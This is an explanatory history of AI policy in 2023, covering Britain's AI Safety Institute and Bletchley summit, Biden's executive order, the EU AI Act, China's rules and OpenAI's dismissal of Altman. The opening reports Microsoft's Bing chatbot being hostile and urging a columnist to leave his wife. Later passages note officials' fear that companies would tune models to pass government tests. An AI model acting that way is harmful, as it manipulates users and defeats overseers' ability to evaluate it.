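Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, used a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did. It was hostile in some conversations, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. The episode did little lasting harm, but it showed that a very large company had failed to predict how its own product would behave.

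The next month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, who had just incorporated his own AI company. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that many in the industry dismissed the idea as unenforceable. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

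At the beginning of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. His team, which included Sutskever, had won the 2012 image recognition contest, and he now admitted to some regret about his life's work. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

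Company heads could sign the May statement because it didn't ask them to do anything. The March letter asked for something expensive, and most of them didn't sign it. The wording, chosen by a few small organisations, therefore had a large effect on who appeared to be worried. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Without such groups, ChatGPT could have had a different effect on politics. One online commenter imagined a world in which people took the chatbot as proof that AI was helpful and easy to control, no eminent scientist was willing to mention extinction, and Britain held a summit on innovation. This scenario is easy to believe, since the British government was moving towards a focus on innovation in March.

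### Kingdon's policy windows

Public alarm often passes without producing a policy. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain when it does produce one in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on about 250 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run more or less independently:

- **Problems.** A disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme persuade officials that something needs fixing.
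- **Proposals.** Specialists work on ideas for years, often while nobody in power is listening. The ideas that last are workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of minister and shifts in the public mood alter what leaders want to do.

A policy window is a short time in which the three meet. Somebody usually has to bring them together by attaching a proposal they already favour to a problem politicians have just noticed. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. The window closes when leaders feel they have dealt with the problem, when nobody offers them anything usable, or when the people in office change.

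Each stream has its own causes, so the month in which they meet can be a coincidence even if each stream was predictable. The theory is also very easy to fit to events afterwards, since any policy a government adopted must have had a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. Cases in which one of the three was missing are more informative.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. No summit took place. Ministers had no urgent problem for one to solve, and the committee itself considered many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The pause letter of 2023 contained a specific proposal for dealing with a widely discussed problem, but governments did not want to halt an industry they hoped would make their countries richer.

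Sweden also had ChatGPT and a prominent campaigner, the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics had written 31 of them and politicians 14, and the paper concluded that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. Opinion articles are an imperfect guide to what ministers do. But Swedish ministers could leave much of the work to the EU, which was negotiating its AI Act, while Britain had left the EU and needed its own policy.

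### Britain, March to November 2023

Rishi Sunak became prime minister on 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT appeared. He had good contacts in Silicon Valley, and Britain's economy was suffering from weak productivity growth and high inflation. On 29 March 2023 his government published a White Paper that left AI to existing regulators, who would supervise how people used it. Ministers wrote that specific rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, would be "premature". They mentioned existential risk only in passing, as high-impact but low-probability. Newspapers reported the pause letter the same week.

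In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the Financial Times about a race towards "God-like AI". He suggested confining the most dangerous research to a secure facility and banning it everywhere else. Later that month the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which brought in outside experts to move faster than a department could. Its declared purpose was mostly economic. It was meant to give the country "sovereign capabilities" in AI and get businesses and public services to adopt safe and reliable models. The money was already available when the government later decided to spend it mainly on safety.

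On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at 10 Downing Street. Newstimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Safety Institute to this meeting, but accounts of the meeting differ. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks, that he invited them to a summit Britain was already planning, and that each agreed to let the government test models before release. Ritchie and colleagues write that the visitors argued that Britain could lead such a summit. If Ritchie and colleagues are right, the companies helped to choose the forum in which governments would discuss regulating them.

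The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the statement that the two sides issued that day, records that they discussed existential threats and describes Britain as "well placed to lead" international discussion, but it doesn't mention a summit, so it doesn't settle the matter. TIME's version also has a problem with dates. Its two sources recalled Sunak asking why his visitors had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety published that declaration six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, since organisers collect signatures before they publish, or the sources may have merged two memories. Either way, its publication can't have prompted the meeting, though it may well have helped with what followed.

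In June, less than three months after the White Paper, Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic". Sunak told a London technology conference that the three laboratories would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and he put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which now turned to safety.

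Nobody had worked out what "access" meant. According to TIME, officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They also worried that the companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not require testers to identify themselves.

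The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and narrowed the summit to advanced models. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes the summit's two official topics, which were misuse by people such as terrorists and hackers and loss of control over the systems. In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He invited China over the objections of some in his party, because his team thought an agreement would mean far less without China.

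The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November. It included "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a version of the phrase Sunak wanted, but no binding rules. The next day Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. The summit fell well short of the standard campaigners had set beforehand in *Taking control* (2023). To be merely "adequate", it had to accept that advanced AI threatened extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of models.

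Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the summit against what had seemed possible two weeks earlier, when important guests had not confirmed. By that standard, the results were near the top of the plausible range. Both judgements are reasonable. A voluntary testing body was about the most that all the companies and governments attending would accept.

### Who had a proposal and who had access

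| Who | Proposal in spring and summer 2023 | Route to ministers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of three laboratories | Voluntary access for government testers and, by one account, a summit | Private meeting with Sunak |
| Ian Hogarth | A secure facility for the most dangerous research | Chair of the taskforce from June |
| Two think tanks, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Safety standards and perhaps licences for frontier models | A presentation to the prime minister's AI advisers |
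| Tony Blair and William Hague, former party leaders | A national laboratory, Sentinel, to research and test safe AI | Long-standing contacts in both main parties |
| Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause in training | An open letter |
| Researchers on bias and discrimination | Rules for harms from systems already in use | The White Paper consultation and some seats at the summit |

Hogarth had the best access, but the government did not adopt his original plan. It kept the money and the team and gave them the job of testing, which needed no new law and which the companies had accepted. In Kingdon's terms, testing was the proposal most likely to last, since a pause would have hurt the companies and licences would have needed legislation.

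Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, led the preparations for the summit. That June he urged people at an effective altruism conference in London to consider jobs in government, because most policy staff had never heard the arguments about AI risk. The movement had spent years training and paying researchers on the subject, so it had people ready to apply. Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had funding from the movement's donors. Ritchie and colleagues work at GovAI, so their history is partly about their own circle, although it gives more attention to the company heads and the Lords committee than to GovAI.

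### Cheung's study of the crisis

Weak growth and the wish for a global role were as real in March as in June, so neither can explain by itself why the government changed course between those months. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) looks for an explanation by analyzing how people describe a policy problem and how the description affects which responses seem sensible. She finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people presented AI as a threat to the interests of humanity as a whole.

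For example, if a biased program turns down job applicants, the victims are particular people, and an equality regulator looks like the right body to help them. But if all of humanity might be harmed, existing regulators look too small, and a prime minister can claim to be acting for everyone. Cheung concludes that the ability to decide which AI problems policymakers take up is itself a form of power.

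Her method cannot easily show whether talk of a crisis produced the policy or the policy produced the talk, because the two arrived together and a government that wanted a global role had its own reason to talk about a global crisis. There is also no Britain without the crisis to use as a comparison. The order of events helps a little, since the £100 million came before the alarm reached Downing Street and the switch to safety came after. This suggests the sense of crisis had more effect on what the money was for than on whether Britain would spend it.

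Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, calls the extinction threats "purported" and argues that more ordinary damage to shared public life deserves attention. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is real could accept her whole account and still describe it as a government learning something.

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, lists framing as one of several conditions in its case studies of how crises lead to effective governance. Someone also needs clear and legitimate authority to act, channels for coordination must already exist, and the main players' incentives must align. Sunak had a parliamentary majority and the vaccine taskforce as a model. The companies could gain from being seen to cooperate while giving up little.

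### The charge of industry influence

Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She told Perrigo at Bletchley that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Her institute argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that worry about future catastrophe distracted from harm that companies were already causing. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute said that a focus on models that did not yet exist gave the companies building them a reason to take part in the discussions. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups came from Britain and the United States.

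Some who feared extinction from AI made a similar complaint. Andrea Miotti, then at the safety company Conjecture, thought effective altruists had become subservient to the laboratories by mixing so closely with them. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that people in the movement had been warning about AI since before the current laboratories existed, and that many groups Open Philanthropy funded wanted strong regulation despite the industry's objections.

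Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the summit's first day, defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that Britain had not displaced a better host and that without Bletchley there would have been no meeting. But he also gave an example that helps the critics: governments once worried sincerely about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and neglected the flaws in everyday software that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

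The dispute over model weights is better evidence than any of these opinions. A government that only wanted to please the companies would be unlikely to have asked for their most valuable property. But officials gave way within weeks, and TIME reports that they cared more about keeping the laboratories friendly than about pressing them. The companies clearly influenced how far Britain could go. It is less clear that they created the alarm, since Hinton and Russell had expressed it with no company to protect. The final remit was also wider than the critics had feared. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists bias and misinformation as well as loss of control, and Kak welcomed the late addition of nearer-term risks to the summit.

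### Another prime minister or another host

The evidence for a standing national interest starts well before Sunak. Theresa May's government promised in 2017 to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". Boris Johnson asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and his government's 2021 strategy proposed future work on catastrophic risks. London was home to DeepMind, and Gill points out that a post-Brexit Britain would want to offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that lobbyists had petitioned the government for years, and that the world had got worse rather than the lobbyists suddenly more persuasive.

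Those earlier governments produced speeches, strategies and an advisory centre on data ethics, but none built a laboratory to test other people's models. Britain's long-standing interest in global leadership therefore explains the summit better than it explains the institute.

Sunak became prime minister by luck. He had lost the Conservative leadership to Liz Truss in September 2022 and got the job only because her government collapsed within weeks. Her successor could have been someone who cared less about technology. But Labour, the main opposition, wanted to go further than Sunak. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding rules for the companies. After winning the 2024 election, Labour kept the institute and asked Clifford to write its plan for using AI. Blair and Hague had also proposed a laboratory that could have served as a substitute,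 in the same month that Hogarth took over the taskforce.

When Johnson announced his resignation in July 2022, a well-informed observer might have given Sunak a 40% chance of being prime minister at the end of the year. Suppose a British body for testing frontier models was 60% likely by the end of 2023 under Sunak and 25% likely under anyone else. His appointment then explains about 12% of the variance in whether the body existed by then. If the chances by the end of 2025 were 90% and 75%, it explains less than 4%.

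The advisers mattered more to the form of the institute. Sunak's £100 million taskforce could have had a chair who wanted to build a British rival to ChatGPT. If there was an even chance of a safety-minded chair, and testing was 80% likely to become the taskforce's main job under such a person and 35% likely otherwise, the appointment explains about a fifth of the variance in whether testing became the main job. The 35% estimate is the hardest to judge, because by June Sunak had already announced a safety summit and would have looked foolish with nothing to show at it.

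A summit in another country would probably have produced something different. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* studies Bletchley alongside two other early international responses to generative AI, the reports of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in May 2023. The Hiroshima process involved many of the same governments in the same months and led to guiding principles and a code of conduct. But Britain's taskforce predated the summit and could have become a permanent institute without it. Other countries' institutes probably depended more on Bletchley. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the summit's first day, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Martin suggested that the British summit had forced the United States to act.

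A year later, an international network linked ten such institutes, including Britain's, according to Ilott and Leung's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. The later institutes are poor evidence that the idea was inevitable, since they could copy Britain's. TIME put the British budget at about ten times the American one, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called Britain's the only well-resourced institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one moved "as quickly as a tech startup". Anthropic is among the companies the institute tests. TIME noted that the institute often kept secret both its results and whether companies had acted on them.

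The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but it kept its staff and access. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States that the company allowed to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*.

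## Washington and Brussels in 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. That day Fortune carried an AP report on how he had come to care about the subject. It mentioned that Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Within days other outlets were presenting the film as a cause of the order, which would mean that American AI policy was influenced by which film Biden happened to watch that weekend.

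### The president and the film

The story comes from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden and led the work on the order. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign, though they added that the order had been months in the making. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, presented the film as the start of Biden's concern, although Reed had described it as adding to a concern Biden already had.

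Hagy and Jones wrote that it was unclear when Biden saw the film, which opened in the United States on 12 July. The most likely weekend is the first one after it opened. Puzzanghera (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 14, 2023*, lists Reed among the passengers on Biden's helicopter to Camp David, and Petrizzo (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 16, 2023*, lists him again on the way back. But Biden returned to Camp David on 17 August (The American Presidency Project, 2023), so he may have seen it later.

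| 2023 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March | Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, shows him ChatGPT in the Oval Office |
| April | Biden discusses the risks of AI with his council of science advisers |
| May | Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris meet the heads of four AI companies |
| June | Biden questions AI experts and campaigners in San Francisco |
| 12 July | The film opens |
| 14–16 July | Biden and Reed stay at Camp David |
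| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments, and the White House says it is writing an executive order |
| 30 October | Biden signs the order |

Biden's interest more likely began with the March demonstration that Magzter's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar* describes. According to Quartz, he asked ChatGPT to explain a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware to a first grader, and saw an AI-generated picture of his dog behind the Oval Office desk. But if Prabhakar hadn't shown him ChatGPT that day, somebody else would have, because it was the most talked-about product in the country.

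If there was an even chance that Biden would see the film, and seeing it raised the chance of such an order by the end of the year from 90% to 95%, the film would account for less than 1% of the variance in whether the order was issued by then. Even that estimate is generous, because his staff were probably already writing the order.

Reed probably mattered more, at least to the form of the policy. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile, recounts that he had worked for a children's media charity, helped write California's 2018 privacy law and helped set up the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative social media. In spring 2023 three people from the Center told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that a second was beginning. He came away most worried about whether people could tell what is real. He said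 that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". An official with a military background might have thought first about China. Barack Obama also helped draft the policy, according to aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

### From pledges to an order

At the May meeting, the White House told the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked out with the companies what they would agree to. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the resulting commitments, which Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection also accepted. The seven companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect the weights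 of unreleased models from theft. They also agreed to publish what their systems could and couldn't do, and to develop watermarks or similar ways to show that AI had made a picture or recording.

The commitments set no penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that they were to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Officials told Politico that the commitments were what they could get in a month. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, gave a deeper reason in a podcast on Audioboom: private companies had developed modern AI, whereas nuclear weapons and space travel had grown out of government programmes, so the government had to begin by asking the companies about it.

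The October order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), went further. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and gives federal agencies dozens of tasks, such as writing safety standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Its main requirement for companies was to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, so the total measures how much computing the training used. Companies had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of safety tests, but they could still release a model that did badly in those tests.

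Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* calls biosecurity one of the few subjects on which the sprawling order was specific. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would take a little under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

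Training computation is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is a crude guide to danger, because a better method may produce the same ability with a tenth of the computation. Reason (2023) relayed an objection from the investor Paul Graham, who feared that the government would end up regulating private individuals' computers as they improved. The order partly allowed for this by letting the Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds.

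Biden could do all this without Congress because the Defense Production Act of 1950 had already given presidents the power to demand information from industry. A new law would have had to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, where most bills need 60 votes out of 100. In October 2023 the House spent three weeks without a speaker and could barely function. Politico's profile traces the White House's preference for acting alone to 2022, when a national privacy bill that Reed had expected to be like "pushing on an open door" failed even though Democrats controlled both chambers.

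An executive order can't create new powers or its own budget, and it depends on agencies to carry it out. Daniel Ho, quoted in Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*, noted that Washington had struggled to implement earlier executive orders on AI. CNAS's *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023) urged Congress to take up the order's framework within months. Congress did not, so Donald Trump could revoke the order on his own, which he did on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in a 2026 executive order resemble those in Biden's.

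### How the EU's bill came to cover ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The bill treated AI much as the EU treats toys or lifts, whose makers must show that a product is safe for its purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants or marking exams. A large language model has no single purpose, so a firm that built a recruiting tool on one would have had to comply, but the company that trained the model mostly would not.

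The Act needed the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Council noticed the gap first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired it, circulated a draft that would not automatically cover general-purpose systems. Six months later France, then in the chair, proposed giving them some of the duties for high-risk systems. National ambassadors agreed on the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text kept duties for general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later. The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning for such duties since 2021, and OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself.

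The bill already covered general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released. The Council had nearly finished its version by then, but Parliament had not yet fixed its position, and it used the extra months to write much more detailed rules. In June 2023 its members voted by 499 to 28 for a text that would require developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and democracy before selling the models. Developers of systems like ChatGPT would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on.

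By late October negotiators were close to agreeing on a two-level scheme that would place extra duties on the most powerful models. On 10 November French, German and Italian officials rejected any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper later that month the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the Act should go back to regulating how people use AI, because the danger lies there and not in the technology itself.

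Defenders of the rules answered that a small firm can't repair a flaw in a model it rents. If the law regulated only how models were used, the duties would fall on firms that lacked the access needed to meet them. This is a strong argument for making developers share information, though it doesn't by itself justify testing a model for catastrophic abilities.

France had changed its mind in eighteen months, and the obvious difference was Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023 to build its own models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which announced more than $500 million in funding four days before the November meeting. Both governments hoped for a European rival to OpenAI and feared that compliance would cost a young company more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google. This explanation doesn't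 fit Italy, which had no company of similar standing.

The negotiators began their last round on 6 December, sat through the night, and announced a deal late on 8 December. They settled most of the rules for general-purpose models in the first long session and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. The compromise kept the two levels:

- **All general-purpose models.** Developers must document how the model works, give information to firms that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this.
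- **Models with "systemic risk".** Developers must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The three governments got part of what they wanted, since companies could follow a code of practice to show that they complied. But the duties themselves were legally binding, and companies that broke them could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's training-compute threshold was a tenth of Biden's, low enough to cover GPT-4 according to outside estimates.

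Deadlines pushed everyone towards agreement. Spain's presidency of the Council ended with the year, and the European elections in June 2024 would interrupt unfinished bills. The Council's voting rules also mattered, because blocking a law takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy represented about 47% but needed a fourth country to block the law.

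Adding a fourth country is a small enough change to satisfy the minimal-rewrite rule. Suppose that in November 2023 there was a 25% chance of another country joining them, and that binding duties for general-purpose models by the end of 2024 were 35% likely if it did and 90% likely if it did not. Under these assumptions, the fourth country's choice accounts for about 31% of the variance in whether the duties were adopted, far more than Biden's film does on any reasonable guess. The 35% is the doubtful figure, because governments that can block a law often settle for weakening it.

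### ChatGPT a year earlier or later

GPT-3 had been available for more than a year by November 2021, so a public chatbot was possible then, though it would have been worse than ChatGPT. The Council would have had to respond to it just as Slovenia was proposing to leave general-purpose systems out, and France would have taken the chair weeks later with no Mistral to protect. Binding duties would probably have come sooner and met less resistance, unless an earlier ChatGPT had also produced an earlier Mistral. In Washington, Biden's party would still have controlled Congress for another year, but that might not have helped much, given that the privacy bill failed.

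Delaying ChatGPT's release until November 2023 would have mattered more. Parliament would have voted that June without a famous chatbot to worry about, and the negotiators, with less to disagree about, might have finished the Act before ChatGPT came out. The law would probably have contained something like the Council's vague clause. Stronger rules would have required an amendment, and the Parliament elected in 2024 would have had to consider it while European leaders were increasingly worried about falling behind the United States.

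Biden signed his order eleven months after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT had been released a year later, the same interval would have put the signing on 30 October 2024, six days before the presidential election. The order's deadlines ranged from 90 to 365 days, so even the earliest would have fallen eight days after Trump took office. Biden's staff might have worked faster, or decided that an order in the last week of a campaign was pointless. Either way, companies would have spent almost no time under the reporting rule.

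Suppose there was a 66% chance that a popular chatbot would exist by June 2023, when the European Parliament voted. Suppose also that the chance of binding EU duties for general-purpose models by the end of 2024 was 80% if the chatbot existed by then and 50% if it didn't. The chatbot's timing would then explain about 10% of the variance in whether the EU had binding duties by the end of 2024. If the chances by the end of 2027 were 92% and 85%, timing would explain about 1% of the variance in whether it had them by that date. The American executive order was more sensitive to timing because it stayed in force only as long as a president wanted it to.

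### Four governments and the same shock

China acted first among the four largest players in AI policy. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, approved rules on deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI, and in July it and six other agencies issued the final version. Companies that offered chatbots to the public had to keep their output consistent with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion needed a security review. The final rules were milder than the draft and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public.

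| Government | What it did in 2023 | Instrument | Institution or interest that explains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Set up a testing institute and held a summit | Government decisions and voluntary access to models | A wish for influence outside the EU, and a taskforce that already had money |
| United States | Obtained company pledges, then required reports | Voluntary commitments, then an executive order | Most leading companies were American, and Congress was divided |
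| European Union | Agreed on duties for general-purpose models | A binding law | A tradition of product regulation, and a bill already under negotiation |
| China | Required security reviews and control of chatbot output | Binding rules from a regulator | The state's existing control of online content |

Each government used a tool it already had. Britain had the least leverage over the companies. Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) put investment in British AI at $4.4 billion in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure, and Sunak's AI minister said no bill was planned for the next session of Parliament. Britain could still offer a summit and a laboratory, even though it could not give orders to OpenAI.

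The comparison supports a structural explanation of the instruments governments used. A different American president in 2023 would have faced the same Congress, and a different Commission president would have inherited the same bill. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether governments were bound to act at all, because some may have acted only after seeing others do so. If four governments each independently have a 50% chance of acting, all four will act about 6% of the time. If one has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance of following it, all four will act about 36% of the time.

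Washington and Brussels did watch each other. The White House consulted 20 governments about the July commitments, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and said the commitments should support the British summit and Japan's work in the G7. When Biden announced them, he said that "all the G7 is focusing on the same thing" (The White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The EU settled on a computing threshold less than six weeks after Biden's order had used one, and researchers on both sides of the Atlantic had been recommending the idea.

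It is harder to say whether Britain or the United States led. The White House was already writing the executive order in July, which doesn't fit Ciaran Martin's suggestion that Britain's summit forced the United States to act. A British official also told Bloomberg that the Americans had mentioned their plans for a safety institute months before the summit. The summit may still have determined the week in which the order and the institute were announced. Harris announced the institute in a speech in London, which she also used to shift the argument, asking whether losing a healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the patient.

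Another weakness is that all four cases are governments that acted. India's government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI, and Japan relied mainly on voluntary guidelines. Both countries had the same news and many of the same products as the four that acted.

China is the most independent of the four. The White House did not consult its government, and its rules grew out of an earlier set that its regulator had approved before ChatGPT's release. But its rules were mostly about what chatbots might say to the public. They are good evidence that a state that controls information will also control a new source of it, but they do little to show that governments would, on their own, have worried about AI escaping human control.

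## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, a week after France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Britain and the United States were relying on AI companies to keep voluntary promises, so it mattered whether anyone inside a company could make its managers keep them. OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers to do so. Five days later it agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

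### What the board could do

The board governed the charity, which controlled the commercial company that OpenAI had set up in 2019. Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can replace them, but a charity has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury in 2026 that a charity's directors must be loyal to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI had warned investors that the mission came before their profits and that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

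The directors had plenty of power but few ways to find out what was happening at the company. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but worked only if managers kept the board informed. Helen Toner, another director, worked at the Georgetown technology policy centre that Open Philanthropy had funded. She told the court that she had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

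At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. By the end of July three had left for unrelated reasons. Reid Hoffman was an investor with interests in other AI companies, Shivon Zilis was an executive at one of Musk's companies, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, was running for president. The remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. Four of them voted to dismiss Altman: Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Altman and Greg Brockman held the other two seats. If two of the three who left had stayed and supported Altman, the vote would have been tied.

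Sutskever confirmed that these departures mattered. In his October 2025 deposition, which LessWrong reproduces as *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but hadn't thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### Why four directors voted against Altman

Sutskever had discussed his complaints with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining executives and setting them against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He didn't send the memo to Altman, who he thought would find a way to stop the discussions.

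Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her claims about why Altman had left Y Combinator, his previous employer, without checking them with the executive who had told her. When asked why he hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman for a pattern of behaviour, not any one action. She described deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's procedures. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman disagreed with these descriptions when Musk's lawyer put them to him at the trial.

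One complaint was directly about safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo covered a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed it.

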